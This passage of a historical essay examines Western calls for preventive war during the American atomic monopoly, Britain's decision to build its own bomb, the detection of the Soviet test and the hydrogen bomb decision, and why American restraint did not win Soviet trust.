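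Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons in January 1948 that the best chance of preventing war was to bring matters to a head with the Soviet government before it was too late. In October he told a Conservative conference that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. He was blunter in private. The American ambassador in London reported in April 1948 that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed, and believed that they would yield. *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55* (Ruane, 2023) repeats a historian's remark that there were "so many Winston Churchills" and finds that this also makes his attitude to Moscow hard to describe. After returning to office in 1951, Churchill spent much of his last term seeking a summit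 with the Soviet leaders.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked at Los Alamos, is often quoted as wanting an immediate attack. He supposedly said that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the quotation through two later books to an article published in Life magazine in February 1957, after von Neumann's death. Blitz counts it as a real call for war because it set no terms that the Soviet Union could have met to avoid attack. But the quotation was published about seven years after he supposedly said it, and it is poor evidence of what he advised the government to do.

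### What Russell meant

The case of the British philosopher Bertrand Russell is much better documented. Russell had opposed the First World War. After Hiroshima he thought that only a world government with overwhelming force could save civilisation, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to one. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed pressing Moscow to accept international control of nuclear weapons.

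In September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that only an American war of conquest could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" one. In October he published a milder plan in which the United States would lead a confederation open to everyone, and war against the Soviet Union would be justified if it still refused to join after time to reflect. He added that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, lists the conditions Russell had set for such a war: the state could not be persuaded peacefully, the war would be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government would be democratic, and its purpose would be to make later wars less likely.

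Russell's fear for Europe made him more urgent. *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, a newspaper report of his October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, describes the war he predicted if fighting began after the Soviet Union had the bomb. Soviet troops would occupy the Continent and American troops Britain. The Americans would then bomb the Continent, and the Soviets would bomb Britain. That December he told the Royal Empire Society in London that the West should form an alliance strong enough to offer Moscow a choice between joining and war. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

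By the following spring he no longer thought so. On 5 May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American who had sent him a proposal for compulsory inspection. Professional strategists had told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Red Army from reaching the Channel, and that the West would be in a better position in a few years. He expected the Soviets to send almost the whole educated population of Western Europe to labour camps, where most would die. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote (the text is in *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, an entry in the catalogue of his correspondence; Russell 1948). He preferred to wait if the West could hold its lines in Germany and Italy by doing so, but he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and hoped he was wrong.

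Perkins separates three positions. The first is that the West should simply attack. The second is that it should attack unless Moscow accepted controls, and that Moscow probably would. The third is the same, except that Moscow probably wouldn't. He finds that Russell never took the first position, took the second in public from 1945 to 1947, and took the third only in the letter to Marseille. Blitz would not call any of Russell's public statements advocacy of preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks the court for a death sentence wants the death sentence. Perkins's reply reduces the disagreement to one of wording, since he doesn't mind whether people call the policy preventive war, so long as they understand that it was conditional.

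The philosopher Douglas Lackey thought the condition made little difference, because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have stayed socialist. That is a fair reading of Russell, but Lackey's objection is stronger from the Soviet government's point of view, since Stalin had already rejected foreign managers and inspectors when nobody was threatening him. The difference between threatening war and planning it matters a good deal in judging Russell morally, but it would have done little to reassure Moscow.

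One can write the bet behind the ultimatum as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that Moscow gives way, *q* the chance that leaving it alone leads to an atomic war later, *A* the cost of a war now and *B* the cost of a later one. If nothing else matters, the threat is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *A* < *q* × *B*.

Russell thought *B* was far greater than *A* and that *q* was high. The threat could then be worth making even if *p* was low, which explains why he still endorsed the threat in May 1948, when he expected it to fail. In an article that April, he ranked a stable division of the world as the best outcome but thought it unlikely. That is roughly what happened, and Perkins concludes that, at least in the letter, Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence.

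Russell's earlier confidence that Moscow would give way was also doubtful. Kennan warned in a 1947 article that "tactless and threatening gestures" could leave the Soviet government unable to yield even when it recognized that yielding was sensible. Blitz regards Russell's failure to answer Kennan as a weakness. Stalin's conduct in 1945 supports Kennan. He would not give way over the Bulgarian cabinet for fear of seeming intimidated, so he was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors under a public threat of war.

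The argument over what Russell had said began with a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell replied that, if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", the alternatives were war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission, and that the choice between the first two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack at once. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered it the same way half a century later. In the talk itself, Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that Moscow would see it could not win a war, and he had the condition about Soviet policy printed in italics. But he also said that the alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world", and a listener could understandably have missed the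 condition.

Russell later added to the confusion by contradicting himself. In 1948 he denied that he had urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted he had once hoped that threats might make the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that the story was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He explained that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He blamed his earlier denials on a bad memory.

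Blitz thinks Russell became confused under pressure from his critics. Perkins suspects that he really had forgotten the letter, and then blurred the record to make it look like his milder public position. Perkins's explanation fits the dates better, since Russell's 1953 denial refers readers to a 1951 letter in which he had admitted making the proposal. Russell's reputation suffered in any case. Bone reports that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements as incompatible with his presidency of the club.

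### Matthews and Anderson

The most prominent official calls came in the summer of 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended. North Korea had invaded South Korea in June, and many Americans expected a wider war. In Boston on 25 August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that the United States should be willing to do anything for peace, even start a war to compel cooperation. He said this would make Americans the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and Truman reprimanded Matthews but kept him in his post. Reporters in Washington wrote that Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, was making the same case in private. Truman dismissed Johnson in September, mainly for other reasons.

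Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College in Alabama, told a local newspaper that if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". He added that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The air force suspended him at once, and he retired at the end of the year. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called a weapon of dictators.

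Anderson had been more careless than his colleagues, but others shared his view. Gentile found that support for preventive war was widespread among American air planners after 1945, and that their leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans strongly believed their country should never strike first. Supporters are therefore hard to count, since a speech about the need to "seize the initiative" could be an argument for a surprise attack or only for a larger budget.

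Time saw an obvious flaw in Anderson's offer. He evidently meant the factories by "nests", and bombing them would not destroy the bombs the Soviet Union had already made and hidden. The magazine guessed that there were more than 10 and fewer than 60. The offer would not have had this flaw before August 1949, because the Soviet Union had no bombs yet. But nobody in Anderson's position made such an offer in public while the monopoly lasted.

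### The case against war in NSC 68

The fullest official statement of why the United States should not attack, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, also dates from 1950. Truman ordered a review of American strategy in January, and Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote the paper between February and April. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. *NSC 68* compared four options: continuing current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. Truman adopted its conclusions as policy that September.

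NSC 68 took the case for war seriously. Some supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and was holding back its armies only because it was convenient. Others thought that democracies would never mobilise properly until a war forced them to, which NSC 68 called "a powerful argument in the light of history". Its first objections were military. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which would probably not make the Kremlin surrender or prevent it from taking most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, in which Western Europe's free institutions would be destroyed.

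NSC 68 also gave reasons that did not depend on the military balance. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had honestly tried to avoid it, and these doubts would be even more common in Western Europe. A victor with that reputation would struggle to build a stable international order and would be little closer to winning the contest of ideas. The paper therefore rejected preventive war but allowed a preemptive attack to counter "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered".

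It also dealt with Russell's and Churchill's alternative in a single clause, saying that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. It stated this as a fact about the country and gave no argument for it.

### Which reasons mattered most

Until 1948, the shortage of bombs would have been reason enough to refuse preventive war. But the shortage was partly a choice, so it can't be the whole explanation. A president who meant to attack before the Soviet Union caught up would have made sure he had the bombs and crews to do it, but Truman went almost two years without finding out how few bombs he had.

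The likely loss of Western Europe was the strongest practical objection throughout the period, and extra bombs did not remove it. The Harmon committee's finding that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not bring victory became, according to Holloway, an assumption of the Offtackle war plan later in 1949. A preventive war would have brought immediate disaster on the countries the United States had just promised to defend, including France and the Netherlands. Russell accepted this consequence in his letter to Marseille.

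Even if the United States had won, bombing could only have delayed a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists would still have known how to make one, and their government would have had an excellent reason to try again. To stop them for good, the Americans would have needed inspectors or soldiers all over the country. In August 1948 Kennan's policy staff wrote that the United States could not expect to occupy the whole Soviet Union, because of its size, its population and the differences in language and custom. NSC 68 described the task of restoring order after a surprise attack as "appalling", though the attack it discussed would have come after years of American isolation. In the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone discusses what he calls the "preventive war paradox", the tendency of such wars to leave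 an attacker facing a more hostile future than the one it wanted to avoid. His main case is the 1930s, but the paradox also applies to an American attack on the Soviet Union.

Allied opinion mattered because the bombers needed foreign bases. A British government would have had to let them take off from Britain knowing that Soviet bombers would retaliate against British cities. NSC 68 argued that the American public would probably support a war once it began, and that the damage would therefore come afterwards.

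The moral objection is harder to weigh, because it is easy to object to a war that one cannot win. Truman raised it in July 1948, when he told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", though by then he had a reputation to defend. The behaviour of the people who disagreed with him is better evidence. If preventive war had been an ordinary policy option, air force officers would not have needed to speak about it cryptically, and Anderson could have argued for it in a staff paper and kept his job. The moral taboo seems to have stopped officials from developing the idea into a policy. It is much less certain that the taboo would have held if the air force could have promised a quick victory with Western Europe intact.

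### How near the policy came to adoption

Historians disagree about how seriously American officials considered preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg argued in his article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in official Washington. H-Diplo, a scholarly forum for diplomatic history, reports that he still thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars allow, and links this to his view that the military balance shapes foreign policy. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows the question from 1945 to 1955. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), George Quester instead asks why a country with such a strong theoretical reason to act gave the idea so little sustained attention. Silverstone argued in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a norm against striking first restrained both Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower.

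These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different years. Trachtenberg's article deals with 1949 to 1954, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs and American planners could see the danger growing. Quester mainly asks about the four years before that, when the Soviet Union could not have answered an attack with atomic weapons. Calls for preventive war were louder after the monopoly ended than during it. Governments and generals feared the Soviet bomb more once it existed, but the best opportunity to prevent it had passed by then.

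Military papers from the monopoly years contain the beginnings of a policy of striking first. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs wrote that if an enemy was plainly gathering its forces, the government should press for a quick political decision while preparing to strike first if necessary. In 1947 their board on the Bikini tests wanted Congress to redefine aggression so that the president could act against a country that was readying atomic weapons for use against the United States. Under a loose enough definition, building a bomb might have counted as readying one, but Congress passed no such law. The Pentagon's Broiler and Trojan war plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, although Perkins, relying on a 1987 book, wrongly describes them as plans for a surprise attack.

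The United States never came close to adopting preventive war as policy between 1945 and 1949. No president asked for a plan to carry it out, and the one formal review to consider it came after the monopoly had ended and rejected it. Trachtenberg is still right that influential people took the idea seriously. Even Truman toyed with it in an unsent private note in January 1952, when he was frustrated by the armistice talks in Korea. He imagined giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum and destroying Soviet cities if it failed.

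### What Moscow knew and what it could infer

Soviet officials could learn of the public calls from open sources. In September 1946 Novikov reported from Washington that Americans were openly discussing a third world war against the Soviet Union, fought with atomic bombs. A year later Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, denounced American "warmongers" by name at the United Nations, and that November the General Assembly unanimously condemned propaganda for war. When Russell spoke at Westminster School, the British Communist newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, ran the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". It is unclear whether Moscow also learned of Groves's memorandum or Churchill's private remarks.

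Soviet propagandists had every reason to quote the most alarming calls for preventive war, but Stalin seems to have judged, correctly, that the advocates of war did not control American policy. He began the Berlin blockade in June 1948 and approved the North Korean invasion in 1950, and he would hardly have taken either risk if he had thought the Americans were looking for an excuse to attack.

A Soviet analyst could not safely conclude from the American refusal to attack that the United States never would. Suppose that in mid-1947 he thought the American government equally likely to be benevolent or to be waiting for a chance to attack. A benevolent government would refuse to attack, but an opportunistic one with 13 bombs and no way to hold Western Europe would nearly always refuse too. If an opportunistic government would have refused nine times out of ten, the refusal should have raised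 his estimate that the government was benevolent from 50 per cent to only about 53. If the United States had been strong enough to win quickly, so that an opportunistic government would have refused only one time in ten, the same refusal should have raised his estimate to about 91 per cent.

The analyst would have learned more from the reasons for the refusal. The shortage of bombs would end, and NATO might one day be able to hold the Rhine, but moral revulsion and the fear of ruling a conquered Russia could last much longer. NSC 68 gave both kinds of reason, but it stayed secret until 1975, and an early copy might not have reassured the Kremlin. Like the advocates of preventive war, it warned that the time to act was running out, and it named 1954 as the year when the danger might become disastrous. It rejected war in favour of a military build-up, covert support for unrest in Eastern Europe,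 and pressure meant to change the Soviet system from within.

In 1950 Moscow could see how Truman treated the people who spoke out for preventive war. Anderson's suspension was a useful signal, because the air force lost a senior officer and others had reason not to repeat what he had said. Matthews's case was less reassuring. He had proposed starting a war while running one of the armed services, and he stayed in office for almost another year before Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

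## 1946–1952: how the allies responded and how the monopoly ended

Britain, France and the rest of Western Europe had no atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 either, and American bombers could have reached London or Paris at least as easily as Moscow. No Western government seems to have worried much about this, but Britain still built a bomb of its own. The allies faced the same weapon as Stalin but feared the country that held it far less, so their behaviour helps to separate the effects of the bomb from the effects of distrust.

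### How Britain lost its share in the project

Roosevelt and Churchill had merged their countries' atomic projects at Quebec in August 1943 and agreed that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* recounts that Churchill gave Britain's consent on 1 July 1945 without consulting his cabinet. The September 1944 note in which the two leaders agreed to keep Bohr quiet also promised that "full collaboration" on atomic energy would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. The American copy then went missing, apparently because someone had filed it with naval papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, referred to ships' guns.

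Gordon Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the promise broke down. In November 1945 Truman signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When the British asked for help with a plutonium plant the following spring, he replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. Attlee argued that Britain had given up building plants at home during the war for the joint project, and was entitled to the knowledge it had produced. The Americans answered that a plant in Britain would be dangerously exposed in another war. They also said they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control.

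Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. According to Andrew Brown, the bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced had originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. It became much stricter after the Canadian spy ring, which included a British physicist, came to light during the debate. The act created a category of "restricted data" that covered making weapons, producing nuclear material and using it to generate power. An American who passed such data to a foreigner could face the death penalty if the aim was to injure the United States, or 20 years in prison if it was only to help another country. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

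Britain and the United States went on cooperating where the Americans needed something. Under an arrangement of July 1946 they split new uranium ore equally, and British stocks piled up while American plants ran short. In a 1948 letter in the State Department's atomic energy files, an American official admitted that the United States had let the wartime relationship lapse and had reopened negotiations when its supply of raw material "became acute". Under a new understanding that the two countries reached with Canada in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information in nine areas. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb.

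Roosevelt's written promise to Britain, his country's closest ally, lasted less than two years. Truman probably believed he was keeping his own word, but he had inherited the agreement without knowing what it meant, and Congress had not been a party to it. The episode was a clear example of why a rival might worry about what a president's successors would do. Moscow may have known of it, since Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, was a Soviet agent.

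### Why Britain built its own bomb

British leaders at first accepted the American lead and saw no conflict between that and wanting a British bomb. According to OUPblog, Bevin told his cabinet colleagues in the autumn of 1945 that it would be worth sharing atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union and "trusting to their good faith". Time reported that he and Churchill urged the House of Commons that November to accept a temporary American monopoly. Churchill also told the House that month that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him.

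The best-known explanation of the decision comes from a committee meeting on 25 October 1946. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, argued that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Bevin arrived late and overruled them. He said he didn't want an American to talk to any future foreign secretary as Byrnes had just talked to him, and that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The words are not in the official minutes. The British Academy traces them to Michael Perrin, an official at the meeting who repeated them in a 1982 BBC documentary, so the wording may have changed in the retelling.

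On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers authorised work on atomic weapons at the only meeting their committee held. The British Academy's chronology shows that Dalton and Cripps were not among them. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022), written for the British government, suggests that they were left out because Britain was close to bankruptcy.

Attlee did not want Britain to depend on the United States. He had written to Bevin in November 1946 that Britain should not let the Americans think it could not get on without them. He later recalled, in words quoted by Ros Taylor in *After Hiroshima, why did Britain need the bomb?*, that "we couldn't allow ourselves wholly to be in their hands". The United States had withdrawn from European affairs after the First World War and might do so again, and the North Atlantic Treaty was still two years away. Margaret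 Gowing, the official historian of the British project, agreed that a country that wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent had to make its own. She also thought the decision was almost instinctive, because ministers assumed that a great power had to have every major new weapon.

Attlee's remark should not be given too much weight. In a survey of decades of government papers, the British Academy finds "scarcely any trace" of the doctrine, associated with Charles de Gaulle, that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in anyone else. The British wanted their own bomb partly so that the Americans would take them seriously as partners, but this took a long time to work. Congress allowed a little more sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951), and Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen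 bombs.

The British did come to fear American judgement. In late 1950, when Chinese troops were driving back the American-led army in Korea, a remark by Truman at a press conference suggested that he might use the bomb. Attlee flew to Washington within days, carrying, according to Time, "the hopes & fears of most of western Europe". In the House of Commons the following March, a member named Blackburn complained that the British people would be "the first targets" in a war, yet British observers had seen no American atomic explosion since 1947 (Hansard). The people raising these concerns feared that the United States would start or widen a war in which the Soviet Union would attack Britain, and none of them suggested that the United States might attack Britain.

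### The governments that asked for protection

The governments of continental Western Europe mostly wanted more American power in Europe, and the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad later called the American position there an "empire by invitation". In March 1948 France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty with Britain, partly to persuade Washington that they were worth defending. A year later all five signed the North Atlantic Treaty with the United States. Belgium had meanwhile agreed to sell the whole output of the world's richest uranium mine, in its Congo colony, to the Anglo-American purchasing agency, so it was supplying the monopoly's raw material.

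These governments could be confident that the Americans would not bomb them, but they had less reason to be confident that the Americans would defend them, because American war planners expected to abandon the Continent at first. None of these governments could afford a bomb in the 1940s, so they tried to reduce the risk of being left undefended with a treaty and requests for American troops and equipment. France could afford a bomb by the late 1950s and tested one in 1960.

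A state can therefore trust the holder of a powerful weapon not to attack it and still refuse to depend on the holder's goodwill. A dependent state lets others decide whether to defend it, what to tell it, and when to risk a war in which it will suffer. Britain trusted the Americans about as much as one great power ever trusts another, but to avoid depending on them it still spent money it did not have.

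The allies' trust in the Americans does not show that Stalin should have trusted them too, because the allies knew far more about the Americans than he did, were receiving American money, and feared the Red Army. But Stalin's decision to build a bomb, though commonly taken as evidence that he expected an American attack, does not show this by itself, since Attlee made the same decision without expecting one.

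### How long Americans expected to be alone

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied enormously. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects most of those below.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
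| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least four years, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after Trinity. In 1944 Bush and Conant had guessed that the American lead would last three or four years, the closest estimate in the table.

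The people who knew the most secrets tended to make the worst forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American agency had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought poorly of Soviet engineers. Physicists outside his inner circle had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them. Gordin argues that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down. His mistake was to judge the Soviet economy as if an ordinary government ran it. Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and let civilians go short. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet spying in his forecast, though he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

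Many forecasters did not specify whether "five years" meant five years to a working reactor, to a test, or to a stockpile large enough to be a threat. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. The air force, which would carry the bombs, preferred short estimates, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, preferred long ones.

The CIA had almost no information from inside the Soviet Union. Gordin stresses how hard it was to get, since the agency had no agents there and the Soviet authorities caught nearly all of those it later parachuted in. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, blames Washington more. Groves's wartime intelligence unit had concluded by late 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. After the war the government dismantled the unit and was slow to replace it, because everyone assumed the Soviet bomb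 was years away. The resulting lack of good intelligence then led to more forecasts that there was plenty of time. Burr gives an example that supports Houghton. American agents had learned in detail about a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany that made distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the CIA analysts who wrote the estimates did not take it into account. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

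### Air filters and rainwater

The United States detected the test only because a few officials had prepared for one. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for a warning system, and in September 1947 Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. A provisional network was running by the spring of 1949. On 3 September one of its aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska, and the radioactivity on its filters set off alert number 112.

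Burr describes the three weeks of checking that followed. More flights collected air samples, and the navy found debris in rainwater it had been quietly collecting in Alaska and Washington since April. The Americans warned London that the contaminated air would pass north of Scotland, and British aircraft sampled it. Britain thus helped to confirm the end of the monopoly, although Congress had cut off atomic cooperation with it. Chemists at Tracerlab, a private company, and at Los Alamos analysed the samples separately. On 9 September the CIA director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later republished, but he could not yet tell him the cause.

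Truman and several of his officials doubted that the Soviets had tested a bomb, according to HistoryCentral. They had some reason to, since their own experts had told them for years not to expect one so soon, and a reactor accident would also have put radioactive material into the air. Chemists could distinguish an accident from a bomb by the age of the debris, because a reactor builds up its waste over months while a bomb produces all of it in an instant. The Los Alamos chemists found that most of the radioactivity came from material probably no more than a month old. The air force's analysts concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium casing between 27 and 30 August. A panel led by Vannevar Bush, which included Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence and agreed. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September but seems never to have been fully persuaded. In January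 1953, a few days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced that the Russians had a working bomb.

The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had not known that the Americans could detect a test. He had wanted to keep the Soviet test secret to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their own programme. In Congress, Hillenkoetter maintained that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months. A Republican senator called the error a "very bad mis-estimate".

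After greatly underestimating the pace of the Soviet bomb program, American analysts began to overestimate it. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 25 to 45 by mid-1951. It suggested that 200 bombs, which the Soviets might have by 1954 or 1955, could knock the United States out of a war. Burr reports that the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

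### The hydrogen bomb decision

Within weeks of Truman's announcement, American officials were arguing about a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light atoms and might be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one. Strauss, Senator McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller wanted an all-out effort because they thought the Soviet Union might build one first.

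The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an effort to build the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Six of them, including Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, and thought that this might set an example and limit how destructive wars could become. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They pointed out that the pledge would not require inspectors, because a country could not finish a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and others would probably detect the test. If Moscow cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. Their proposal avoided the problem of inspection that had defeated the Baruch Plan, and the detection of the Soviet atomic test had just shown that this approach might work.

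Truman referred the question to Acheson, who was now secretary of state, David Lilienthal, who was now chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Louis Johnson. Lilienthal had grave doubts but signed their recommendation to go ahead. When they brought it to the president on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could make such a bomb. They said yes, and the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Nobody had presented the Soviet government with the proposal for a joint pledge.

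The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, later doubted that American restraint would have mattered. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. Sakharov knew the Soviet project from the inside, but he was not present for Stalin's decisions. His argument is a good one against the unconditional renunciation, but a weaker one against Fermi and Rabi's idea, which did not require either government to believe the other. The Americans set off their first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a less powerful thermonuclear bomb the following August.

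The stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs grew even faster than before, from 170 in 1949 to 841 in 1952 by the official count. On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman had also ordered the review that produced NSC 68. He hesitated over the cost of the military build-up it recommended until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American military spending then more than tripled within three years.

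### Whether either side became more trusting

Losing the monopoly made the Americans more afraid, because their cities would soon be within range of Soviet atomic attack. Calls for preventive war intensified. In an April 1950 paper, the CIA assumed that if the two countries outlawed the bomb, the United States would keep the agreement and the Soviet Union would break it whenever that was useful. The Soviet delegation under Gromyko had been no more willing to rely on American promises in 1946.

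Stalin became more confident, but not necessarily more trusting. The historian Evgueni Bajanov, whom Burr cites, lists the Soviet bomb among the things that encouraged Stalin to approve the North Korean invasion. The CIA saw no apparent change in Soviet policy or tactics by April 1950 and expected none that year. That forecast proved wrong within three months, when North Korea invaded the South, but the CIA had also warned that the Soviets would probably take greater risks as their relative strength grew. It thought war could also start by miscalculation while each side was armed and suspicious of the other. The intelligence staffs of the State Department and all three armed services dissented from the CIA's paper and disagreed among themselves.

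The Soviet bomb gave Stalin some of what he had wanted in August 1945, since the Americans could no longer count on attacking without an atomic reply. It also made American guarantees to Europe riskier to honour, and the CIA expected the allies to ask for firmer ones. But the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and the United States had several hundred, so their position was very different from that of the governments that signed arms agreements two decades later. In the three years after the Soviet test, each government had more reason to fear the other than during the monopoly, and neither found a new way to check what the other was planning.

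## Why American restraint did not win Soviet trust

On 15 February 1946, scholars at Yale University circulated a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues 1946), one of the first academic books on the atomic bomb. In his chapter on the United States and the Soviet Union, Arnold Wolfers expected Moscow to break the American monopoly as fast as it could, whatever Washington intended, and thought Americans should not resent it. He wrote that the bomb had put the world's cities "at the mercy of our peaceful intentions". He argued that the Soviet government could no longer risk any step that Americans might see as violating their interests, and he knew of no powerful country that had voluntarily accepted such a position.

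Wolfers supposed that the Soviet leaders were reasonably confident that the United States would not attack, and that they could avoid a clash until they had bombs of their own. Holloway later reached much the same view from Soviet records. Wolfers also thought Britain might avoid the expense of building a bomb because the American one protected it, but within a year Attlee's committee decided to build one.

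### The security dilemma

Political scientists later built general theories of the distrust Wolfers described. The oldest is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains that the dilemma arises because no world authority can enforce agreements. Even if a government is certain that its rival means well today, the rival cannot guarantee that its intentions won't change. So the government arms, the rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and each becomes surer that the other is hostile.

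According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a reassessment of Jervis's earlier work, the security dilemma is worse when attackers have the advantage and when other states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The atomic bomb met both conditions. American bombers might have failed to reach their targets, but a city had no protection against a bomb that got through. A stockpile meant to deter the Red Army also looked the same as one meant to destroy Moscow.

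Jervis proposes a test of whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. If it was, both governments would have been content to keep what they had, and the main obstacle to a settlement would have been fear of being exploited. In that case, much of the conflict would have disappeared if each side could have read the other's archives. He concludes that the theory fits only in part. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945. Historians have found no serious Soviet plan to conquer Western Europe, but Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along.

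The same test is useful for the bomb. If Stalin had read the American files in late 1946, he would have seen that the stockpile was tiny and found no order to prepare an attack, but he would also have found Groves's memorandum on destroying other countries' atomic plants and the Interim Committee's advice to stay ahead. If Truman had read Stalin's files, he would have found no plan to march on Paris. But he would have learned that Stalin was building a bomb while Soviet diplomats proposed to ban it, and that senior Soviet officials had opposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed because it would weaken their other claims. The two men might have worried less about the coming year, but the files would have given them little reason to worry less about the next decade.

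### Why knowing the other side's motives would not have been enough

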